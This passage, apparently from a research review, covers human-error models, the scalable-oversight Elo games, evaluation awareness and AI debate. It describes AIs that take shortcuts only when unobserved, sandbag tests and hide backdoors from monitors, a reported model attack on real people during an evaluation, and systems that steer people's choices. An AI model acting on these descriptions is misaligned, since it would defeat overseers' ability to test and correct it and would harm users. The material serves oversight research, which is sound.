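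Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that used these estimates. The assistant could see where the reward was. It could remind the user of the object, which incurred a small penalty, or tell them where to go, which incurred a larger one. It mostly left users alone when θ was 0.3 or less. It helped moderately forgetful users more, often with a reminder just before they had to turn. When θ was 0.9 or more, it mostly gave directions, because these users would forget a reminder at once.

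### Which assumptions make this possible

This method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's limit because the AI already knows what the user wants, so it never has to consider the opposite explanation, that the user is trying to reach the wrong end and failing. The AI also knows how the maze works and how memories decay, so it only has to infer θ and the current state of the user's memory.

The tests also used simulated users who fitted these assumptions exactly, and the true θ was always among the AI's candidates, so they show only that the inference works when the assumptions are true. A real user might go back to the object out of curiosity, or because they suspect someone has moved it. The AI would classify this person as forgetful and give them reminders they don't need. Milli and colleagues found a similar problem in AIs that left out some of the features a human cared about. In both cases,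 the AI has to explain behaviour using only the factors in its model, even when something else caused it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users.

### How far ahead a person plans

An AI can also try to learn a person's goals and reasoning limits together. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, represent a person as running a step-by-step reasoning procedure and stopping early. Their model estimates the stopping point, called the inference budget, jointly with the person's goals. In chess, a small budget might mean looking only a few moves ahead.

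In a constructed example, a person can go to a café two streets away or a restaurant five streets away, and always chooses the café. On another day both are two streets away, and the person always chooses the restaurant. Suppose an AI sees ten choices of each kind. A logit model that considers only the value of the destination fits them best by treating the person as indifferent, which gives the 20 choices a probability of about one in a million. But someone who prefers the restaurant and plans only three streets ahead would choose this way every time.

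A dislike of walking would explain the same choices. To tell which explanation is right, the AI could show the person both routes. Someone who failed to plan far enough should now pick the distant restaurant, while someone who dislikes walking should still pick the café. Even this test assumes that seeing the routes removes the need to plan but doesn't change what the person wants.

Jacob and colleagues used their model to infer where people were going from their routes, infer what speakers meant from what they said, and predict people's next moves in chess. It matched or outperformed logit models. The inferred budgets also correlated with measures of skill and task difficulty, which suggests that they measure something real. But accurate predictions don't show that the inferred goals are correct, since all four explanations of the user who checks only easy tasks predict the same behaviour.

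### Language models expect people to be too rational

A language model has some assumptions about how people behave before it interacts with a particular user. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested these assumptions with 9,831 choices between gambles, such as a sure $5 or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each question. The models either predicted a participant's choice immediately or reasoned step by step first. The table compares their predictions with people's choices and with the option with the highest expected value in dollars.

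| | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, immediate answer | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, step by step | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o, immediate answer | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

Reasoning moved the models' predictions much closer to expected value than to people's actual choices. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions were closer to what people chose. Part of the gap between the models' predictions and people's choices could come from asking the models to predict a single choice, because the best guess about one person is the more popular option even if only 60% of people take it. This can't be the whole explanation, since the pattern was similar when the models estimated the percentage of people who would choose each gamble.

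Liu and colleagues also asked models to infer what a person liked from what that person chose. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. Training on human ratings may therefore struggle to remove this bias, since raters who share the assumption are unlikely to mark it as a mistake.

An AI that overestimates a user's rationality infers too much from each choice. In a constructed example, one of two plans is better for the user by 1, the AI initially considers each equally likely to be the better one, and the user picks the first plan on two separate occasions. If the user's β is 1, the AI should be 88% sure that the first plan is better. If it assumes instead that β is 5, it will be 99.995% sure. It will then expect to be wrong in about one in 22,000 such cases, but it will be wrong in about one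 in eight.

In the off-switch game, this mistake has two opposite effects. It makes the user seem a more reliable judge, which is a reason for the AI to defer to them. But it also makes the AI overconfident about what they want, which is a reason to act without asking. The second effect should eventually outweigh the first, because the AI's confidence grows with each consistent choice the user makes, while its estimate of their reliability stays the same.

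### Guessing numbers against people

The number-guessing game used to measure depth of reasoning can also test what language models expect from people. Each player guesses a number, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average guess. The game is called a beauty contest, after the economist John Maynard Keynes's example of a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers find prettiest. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five models the rules and a description of their opponents in 16 versions of the game. They collected 50 answers from each model for each version and compared them with people's answers in earlier experiments.

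The table gives average guesses in four of the versions, all with 18 players. The winning numbers were calculated for this report, assuming that a model joins 17 people who guess as the original participants did.

| Opponents and target | People | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, half the average | 27 | 13 | 13 | 20 | 9 | 2 |
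| Undergraduates, two thirds | 37 | 24 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 3 |
| First-year economics students, two thirds | 29 | 19 | 21 | 26 | 23 | 16 |
| Game theory conference audience, two thirds | 19 | 12 | 15 | 21 | 7 | 1 |

HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models often lose by playing "too smart". The table only partly supports this. A guess below people's average isn't necessarily a mistake, because the winning number is also below it. Llama guessed too low in all four games and Gemini in three. Claude was almost exactly right in the first game and clearly too low only in the second. GPT-4o guessed too high in three games, which suggests it underestimated people's reasoning or didn't work out how to respond to it.

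The result is harder to interpret because each model was told that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model that tried to play like a typical opponent should have matched people's average, but 15 of the 16 model averages in the table are below it. The experiment can't show whether the models overestimate people or are bad at imitating them.

The models responded to descriptions of their opponents. In a game with a target of two thirds, Claude guessed 8 on average against people described as scoring high on a test of reflective thinking, and 28 against people described as scoring low. In a separate test of Llama models in the second game in the table, larger models guessed lower, averaging 53 for the smallest model, 34 for one with 70 billion parameters and 18 for one with 405 billion. The winning number lay between the average guesses of the two largest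 models, so greater strategic depth didn't simply bring more accurate expectations of people.

When there are only two players and the target is two thirds of the average, the lower number always wins, so choosing 0 can never be a mistake. Against first-year students, the models' average guesses were between 19 and 26. *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers found no case in which a model correctly explained why 0 was the safe choice. The models could imagine several rounds of reasoning about other players and still miss a case where they didn't need to predict the other player.

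### Tests on newer models

The beauty contest gave the models no feedback, so they couldn't correct a wrong first impression. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used repeated games instead. In one, an inspection game, the player was an employee who could work or shirk, and the employer was an algorithm that took account of how its choices would influence the player. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as people, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned significantly less.

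The three weaker models earned considerably more when they were asked to predict the employer's choice before making their own, and GPT-4.1 then did as well as people. But better predictions can't explain all of the improvement, because Gemini's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 even though its predictions were worse than chance.

In the other game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, players faced three algorithms that reasoned to different depths, for 40 rounds each. GPT-5 adjusted its own depth to each opponent and outperformed people, so at least one recent model can learn how deeply an opponent reasons. However, these opponents followed fixed rules, which are easier to learn than the mixture of habits, misunderstandings and lapses found in people. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and current models are more capable.

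Models did much worse in a contest that pitted them against people and gave them no chance to learn. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, ran tournaments in which two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states and win the states where they make more trips than their opponent. More than 200 people and several language models submitted strategies in late 2025. People took all of the top ten places, even when the number of AI strategies matched the number of human ones. Strategic depth helped only at the right level, and strategies that reflected more or less reasoning had no clear advantage over primitive ones.

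The people in this contest hardly changed their strategies when AI opponents joined. But *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), which reviews 15 studies, notes that people in a beauty contest chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people. So people's expectations of AI also seem to vary from game to game. The review found that the models themselves differed from people in a fairly consistent way, tending to be fairer, more cooperative or closer to Nash equilibrium.

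An AI may mispredict a user's mistakes if it assumes that the user goes wrong where it would. In the task used in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), people were nearly optimal at choosing what to look at and lost accuracy mainly when drawing conclusions. Language models that reasoned at length had the opposite weakness. People and models had similar overall success, so their scores alone would not have revealed the difference. An assistant that assumed these users shared its weakness would help them choose what to look at, when they needed help interpreting it. The Mastermind players in the experiments by Cheyette and colleagues did choose uninformative questions, so where people go wrong also depends on the task.

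More reasoning may not make a model a better stand-in for people either. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) studied how models themselves choose between gambles. When leading conversational models had to learn the odds from a small sample of outcomes, they behaved less like expected-value maximisers and more like people. Leading reasoning models changed their choices less.

### The same knowledge can help or steer

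An AI that can predict a user's mistakes can prevent them or cause them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan demonstrated the second possibility in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). They trained a neural network to imitate the choices of hundreds of people in laboratory tasks, and then trained a second system to influence this simulated person. Finally, they tested the second system on real people in three tasks:

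- People repeatedly chose between two options that sometimes paid a reward. The system decided when each option would pay, but had to give both the same total number of rewards. It still got people to choose its target option about 70% of the time.
- People had to press a button when they saw one symbol and hold back when they saw another. By changing the order of the symbols, the system caused nearly a quarter more mistakes.
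- People invested money with the system, which decided how much to return. One version learned to maximise its own earnings and another to make the two sides' earnings equal, and each succeeded in moving people's behaviour towards its aim.

Armstrong and Mindermann's limit does not prevent this kind of steering, because a manipulative AI only needs to know what the user will do. All the explanations that fit a person's behaviour make the same predictions, so the AI can use any of them. A helpful AI has a harder problem on this point because it has to know what the user wants.

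Like Dezfouli's system, the maze assistant of Zhu and colleagues has a model of the user's errors and a second system trained to act on it, but its aim is different. In a constructed example, users have forgotten the object 60% of the time when they reach the turn, and then guess. Without help, users go the right way 70% of the time overall. Truthful reminders raise this to 100%. If the AI instead gives false reminders to the users who have forgotten, and they believe it, the figure drops to 40%. Users who still remember would notice a false reminder, but an AI that tracks memory well can avoid giving them one.

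This kind of steering needs an accurate model of people in the task at hand, and a general model may be hard to build. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* found that Centaur, a language model trained on data from human behavioural experiments, performed near chance in its tests and didn't reproduce the human strategy. Tailoring arguments to the individual also added little in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Both results suggest that knowing a particular person's weaknesses has so far added little outside narrow tasks. Dezfouli's tasks were narrow and repetitive, so the system had many chances to respond to what each person did.

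The identifiability limit also affects rules against manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI manipulates someone when it pushes them into situations where they act badly by their own reward function. To apply this definition, an overseer would have to separate what the person wants from their errors, which behaviour alone doesn't allow. Some safeguards avoid this problem because they don't require an estimate of θ. In the maze, for example, a written note that the AI couldn't alter would protect the user from false reminders.

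## How oversight fares as the capability gap grows

An AI may outdo its overseer by planning further ahead, knowing more or predicting the overseer's mistakes. Researchers can have overseers and AIs play against each other and count the wins, which measures the overall advantage without separating these causes. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) does this with language models in both roles, calling the overseer the Guard and the AI that tries to defeat oversight the Houdini.

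### Turning wins into a skill score

Engels and colleagues use the Elo scale, which chess players use for their ratings. If the overseer's score is E_G and the AI's is E_H, then

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

With equal scores, each side wins half the time. If the AI's score is 400 points higher, the overseer wins with probability 1/(1 + 10), or about 1 game in 11. If the gap is 800 points, the overseer wins 1 game in 101. Only the difference between the scores affects these probabilities, so adding 100 points to every score changes nothing.

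Each model gets two scores per game, one as overseer and one as the AI under oversight, because a model may be better at one role than the other. Engels and colleagues then compare these scores with the model's general capability, g. Their measure of g is the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. They expect skill at a game to depend on g in three phases:

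- below some level g₁, the model can't really play, and its score stays at a floor, E₁;
- between g₁ and g₂, its score is E₁ + α(g − g₁), so each point of general capability adds α points of skill;
- above g₂, its score stays at a ceiling, E₂.

They tested this on a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it, and the programs' scores followed the three phases. The scores have a ceiling because a player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always reach the next number in the series and finally 21. Once a model has written a program that does this, greater capability can't improve it.

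Oversight of very capable AIs would depend heavily on where performance levels off. If overseers levelled off 200 Elo points above AIs at some task, they would win 76% of the time, however capable the AIs became. If they levelled off 400 points below, using a more capable overseer would not help.

### Results from four games

The main experiments used 14 language models and four games. The success rates below are estimates for an AI whose general capability is 400 points above the first overseer's. They allow for several stages of oversight and assume the number of stages that gives the best result.

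| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general capability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | Both roles improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | Both roles improve, AIs faster | 10.0% |
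| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a narrated story | Overseers improve, AIs hardly at all | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate is less impressive than it looks because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games.

The rates for a 400-point gap are also extrapolations. The models' Chatbot Arena ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were more than 274 points apart. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue and that neither side reaches a ceiling. All the models date from April 2025 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable.

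### Overseeing in stages

In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target. Adding stages narrows the capability gap at each one, but every stage has to succeed.

The calculation is simplest if one point of general capability adds one point of skill in both roles. Let D be the total gap in general capability, n the number of stages, and A the overseer's advantage over an AI of equal general capability. Then

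P(every stage succeeds) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]^n.

Engels and colleagues calculate the success rate for every n from 1 to 20 and pick the best. In a constructed example with D = 800 and A = 400, the best number is four:

| Stages | Gap at each stage | Success at each stage | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

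Adding stages eventually stops helping because each stage carries some risk, however small the capability gap between the overseer and the AI. Here the overseer would lose 1 game in 11 even to an AI of equal general capability.

This is also why success is less likely when the starting gap is wide. With the same advantage of 400, the best plan for a gap of 400 has two stages and succeeds 58% of the time. For a gap of 800, the best plan has four stages and succeeds 33% of the time. For a gap of 1,600, it has eight stages and succeeds 11% of the time, so each doubling of the gap squares the chance of success.

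If the overseer has no advantage at equal capability (A = 0), extra stages reduce the chance of success. With a gap of 400, one stage succeeds 9% of the time and two succeed 6%. Engels and colleagues prove that a single stage is best in this case, and also when the game strongly favours the AI.

In three of the games, overseers gain more from general capability than AIs do, so the best number of stages rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, overseers start with an advantage, but AIs improve faster and eventually overtake them. Two stages are best over a limited range of gaps in that game, and beyond that range one stage is best again.

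A developer would probably have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. If a failure at any point means permanent loss of control, the risk adds up even when each attempt is very likely to succeed. If a developer made one attempt a month with a 1% chance of failure each time, the chance of still having control would fall to half after 69 months. With a 10% chance of failure, that would take less than seven months. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite a US safety standard for nuclear reactors that allows core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

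Multiplying the success rates assumes that the stages are independent. But if one model misses a certain kind of fault, a successor it helped to align may miss it too. A failure at one stage would then make failure at the next more likely.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes the more basic objection that a series of checks never provides a lasting guarantee of alignment. Each change to a system requires a new check, and in general nobody can complete it before the change happens, so the new system acts unchecked for a while. A strictly weaker supervisor can also inspect only a limited part of the system's behaviour. These limits rule out certainty, but they don't establish how likely failure is, and nested oversight could still be worthwhile if each stage were reliable enough.

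### How a skill score differs from β

The Elo formula has the same form as logit choice between two options. An advantage of 174 points gives a 73% chance of winning, and a player with β = 1 has the same chance of picking an option worth 1 more than the other. But an Elo score summarises results in one role at one task, and can be calculated without knowing what the players wanted or believed. To fit β to a player's choices, a modeller must assume how much each option is worth to that player. β could in principle carry over to a new game with known payoffs, whereas a score in Mafia has no direct meaning in Backdoor Code.

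Neither number represents biased beliefs, so an overseer who loses because of careless slips can have the same Elo score as one who loses because of a false belief about the AI. The difference matters because, in the inspection game, raising β helped the overseer with accurate beliefs and harmed the one with a false belief.

A single score also hides a weakness that only some opponents exploit. Suppose an overseer beats nine AIs 95% of the time but almost always loses to a tenth, because the tenth makes a kind of mistake the overseer believes is harmless. The overseer's score will be fairly high, so the formula will predict far too many wins against the tenth.

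*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) represents the gap by giving each player a single capability number. A higher number means a greater chance of answering correctly unaided, and the judge's number is lower than at least one of the two advisers'. The number is easier to interpret than an Elo score because it doesn't depend on the choice of opponents. However, it measures only how often a judge is wrong, not in which direction.

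### Can these games represent human oversight?

The overseers in these experiments were all language models, so the results don't show how well a person would score at any of the games or how quickly they would fall behind. People also don't improve with each new generation of AI, so in nested oversight a human could only be the first overseer, and the later steps would depend on the models in between.

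Chatbot Arena ratings, the measure of general capability, reflect what people like. Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval could raise approval while barely improving correctness. A model trained this way might earn a higher rating without becoming more capable. Engels and colleagues suspect that this explains some irregularities in the counting game.

The games are much simpler than real oversight. The hidden flaws in Backdoor Code were often obvious to humans, and describing an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out. The models also played the adversary because they were instructed to. A model that had learned to do this in training might do it better, but Engels and colleagues couldn't retrain all the models they used, because many are proprietary.

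The rules of each game also determine how much skill matters. In both Debate and Wargames, greater capability helped overseers but hardly helped their opponents, yet the estimated success rates were 51.7% and 9.4%. Much of this difference must come from how hard each game is for a weak overseer. In Backdoor Code, an AI loses if its altered program doesn't work as planned. More capable models produced working versions more often, but overseers caught these just as often as working versions from weaker models. The AIs' steep improvement therefore came more from better programming than from better concealment, and a game that didn't penalise faulty programs might have shown almost no improvement.

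These objections make the percentages unreliable as forecasts. A more useful result is the design principle that an oversight task should favour the overseer when both sides are equally capable, and that greater capability should help the overseer more than it helps the AI. Developers could test candidate tasks for both properties.

Research that builds on this work has so far addressed other questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate improves the judgments that developers use to train a stronger model. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method for limiting what an AI does after deployment, with formal guarantees for tasks that take many steps. Neither paper aims to repeat the four games with newer models.

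### When the AI suspects a test

A skill score is accurate only if both sides try to win. Suppose an AI could win 10 out of 11 games against its overseer, but realises that developers are measuring it and deliberately wins only half. The formula will then rate the two as equal, even though the AI's true score is 400 points higher.

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. The figure comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had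 expected.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) points out that testing AIs in simulated environments relies on their being unable to tell the simulation from the real world. An AI that considers whether it is being tested undermines this common assumption, even if it doesn't conclude that it is or behave differently as a result.

Suppose an AI gains 1 point by taking a shortcut in real use but loses 4 by taking one in a test, because developers who see it will retrain the AI. If the AI can't tell tests from real use, it has to behave the same way in both, so it avoids shortcuts when more than a fifth of its tasks are tests. If it can tell them apart, it takes shortcuts in real use and avoids them in tests, however many tests there are.

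An overseer who models testing and deployment as the same game will form a false belief if the AI behaves differently in the two. In the inspection game, checking is worthwhile only if the AI takes shortcuts more than a third of the time. If the AI takes them in 10% of tests and 60% of real tasks, an overseer who relies on the tests will trust it and expect a payoff of 1.6. The actual payoff is −0.4, while checking would have yielded 0.4. Running more tests would only make the overseer more confident in the 10% estimate.

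Some evidence suggests that AI models behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task's instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, compared with a fall from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. peralice calls the findings tentative because the work took only a couple of days and the comparison covers a single test environment. Fable 5.2 also took almost no shortcuts in most of peralice's other tests, which are designed to tempt models, but it did take them in an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws.

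Anthropic's own figures suggest the same. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research faced this problem with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which noticed tests so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

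Better models of testing would include the AI's beliefs about which situation it is in. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that developers should use game theory to examine whether a test would still be informative if the AI understood its circumstances and reasoned strategically. For AIs that are only partly aware of their situation, AISI points to models of imperfect recall, in which a player can't be sure which of several decision points it has reached.

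An AI can also make the opposite mistake and take reality for a test. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and its justifications were invalid. But a false belief can't fully explain the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

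## Debate and competing advisers before a weaker or biased judge

An overseer who can't check a capable AI's work alone may still be able to judge a dispute between two capable AIs. Debate, one of the four games in the Elo experiments, is the best-known version of this idea. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AIs on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

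In debate, two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, both debaters should do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

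A debate can be short even if the full argument is enormous, because the debaters follow a single line of disagreement until they reach something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. In a version made up for illustration, Alice claims there are 26 primes between 1 and 100, while Bob knows there are 25. Whenever Bob disputes a count, Alice must split the range in two and give a count for each half.

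| Range in dispute | Alice's counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 in 89–91, 0 in 92–94 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 1 in 89–90, 1 for 91 itself | 91 |

The judge now only has to check whether 91 is prime. It equals 7 × 13, so Bob wins. Alice couldn't have avoided this, because if two counts add up to a false total, at least one of them is false. A dispute about a billion numbers would take only about 30 splits.

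Irving and colleagues study the theoretical power of debate by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm. Working alone, this judge can settle problems in the class P, which computers can solve quickly. By checking one AI's answer, it can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. By judging a debate with optimal play, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, which contains P and NP and covers everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. In a small experiment, debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple classifier, which identified the digit with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 59.4% without debate.

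The judge in the theorem has little computing power but makes no mistakes about what it can check. It also needs genuine evidence. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate about how a coin landed is useless if the coin stays hidden.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

The theorem also assumes that the debaters can compute anything, so Bob always knows which half is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe what can happen when he doesn't. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly find out that the number has factors, but not what they are. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. At least one claim is false, but finding out which would take far too long, so Bob has to guess. If he must choose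 among ten ranges at each of three stages, and only one contains a factor each time, he has a one-in-1,000 chance of reaching the false step.

This is the obfuscated arguments problem. According to AISI, dishonest debaters could also win this way in OpenAI's early trials with people. One solution is to make debaters write out the whole argument in checkable detail, but this gives up the efficiency of narrowing a dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead give the debaters different jobs:

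1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how probable it is that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim. At the last level, a human judgement settles the matter.

Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob's probability is, and she gains only if she gets the direction of his error right. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers.

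Bob therefore no longer has to find the flaw, and Alice gains very little by hiding it. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again at the next level, it will be off by about 1 point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with computing power comparable to Alice's, can always find probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth on average. However, the bound on his effort contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each step has to have few subclaims.

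The protocol also makes it harder for an honest prover to win, because Bob can attack a true argument by doubting many of its subclaims a little. To be sure of winning, Alice needs a stable argument, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest ρ.

For example, suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Then ρ is 4. For a chain of ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10. If each subclaim could be wrong 5% of the time, the conclusion could be wrong up to 20% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second.

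If the only arguments for a true answer are unstable, the protocol rejects them. It errs on the side of safety, because true arguments need stability to win but false ones can lose without it. AISI's open tasks include testing the protocol with human participants and measuring how much small changes affect oversight in practice.

### When the judge is noisy or biased

The theorems treat human judgement as the standard of truth. If people are systematically wrong about the final step, the protocol rewards whatever answer follows from their mistake. The possible rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level, which lets an honest prover recover earlier losses. With ρ = 4 and a depth of five, the largest reward at the last step is 4,096 times the reward for the original answer, so the human's verdict can have a large effect on the total reward.

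Random errors by the judge are less of a problem than systematic ones, because they average out over many debates. If the judge checks the last step of the prime-counting debate correctly 73% of the time, the honest debater wins 73% of the time, so honesty is still the better strategy.

But a debater may be able to steer the dispute towards a step so hard that the judge is almost guessing. In the model in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, a debate always ends with a disagreement that the judge must settle, and accuracy falls to about one half if the judge is very weak. The paper's alternative, in which the advisers try to reach agreement, does better for such judges.

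Now suppose the judge firmly believes that 91 is prime, and Alice places the error in her count there. Bob disputes the half containing the error every time, but the judge still sides with Alice. Neither a higher β nor more debates would help. The outcome depends on whether a debater can find any statement that the judge reliably gets wrong. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of holding a fixed false belief about each of 100 possible final steps, there is a 63% chance that a liar can exploit at least one. If the judge instead made fresh random mistakes 1% of the time, lying would succeed only 1% of the time.

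Bob could still win if the rules let him add that 7 × 13 = 91 and the judge accepted it. Debate can therefore correct a judge's false belief only if the judge gives it up when someone points out the error. AISI has asked how other forms of bounded rationality would change the equilibria of debate, but the question remains open, so the best evidence about biased judges comes from experiments.

### Judges with opposing beliefs about COVID-19

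The most direct test is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). The participants were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, selected from 650 candidates. They judged claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was about whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

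Participants first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then discussed it for three rounds with either two copies of GPT-4o arguing for opposite answers or a single copy arguing for an assigned answer that was right about half the time. They could ask questions during the discussion and judged the claim again afterwards. Each format had 448 sessions.

| Participants | Accuracy before → after debate | Accuracy before → after single adviser | Debate's lead afterwards, percentage points |
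|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 (not significant) |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 |

Both groups gained about seven points from debate. Debate's advantage over the single adviser was larger for mainstream participants because the single adviser misled them more. When mainstream participants started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, 39.5% of their final answers were right, compared with 60.9% for sceptics.

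This is good evidence that two opposing advisers are safer than one who may be wrong. It is weaker evidence that debate overcomes bias, because the two groups started with nearly the same accuracy. Their general beliefs about COVID-19 apparently had little effect on how often they misjudged these claims. Debate also corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers that people held with low confidence but only 33.3% of those they held with high confidence, so a dishonest debater would look for errors that people are confident about.

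Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges. After debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%, about the same as people. GPT-4o did better when it used personas matching the participants' backgrounds and beliefs, reaching 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters were also given the persona. But these personas agreed with the human judges only about two thirds of the time, so they are poor substitutes for individual people. Since GPT-4o was also the debater, most of these tests had no capability gap between debater and judge.

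### Human studies from 2026

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people and a more capable debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The claims were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. The AI judges in the table had no assigned beliefs.

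| Judge and format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| People, debate, then a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |

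Debate again helped people where a single adviser did not, but their 57.6% accuracy was not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. Carro and colleagues say the benefit transferred to related claims, although the increase on those claims could easily be due to chance. Voting and deliberation did not significantly improve the accuracy of AI judges, even in larger groups.

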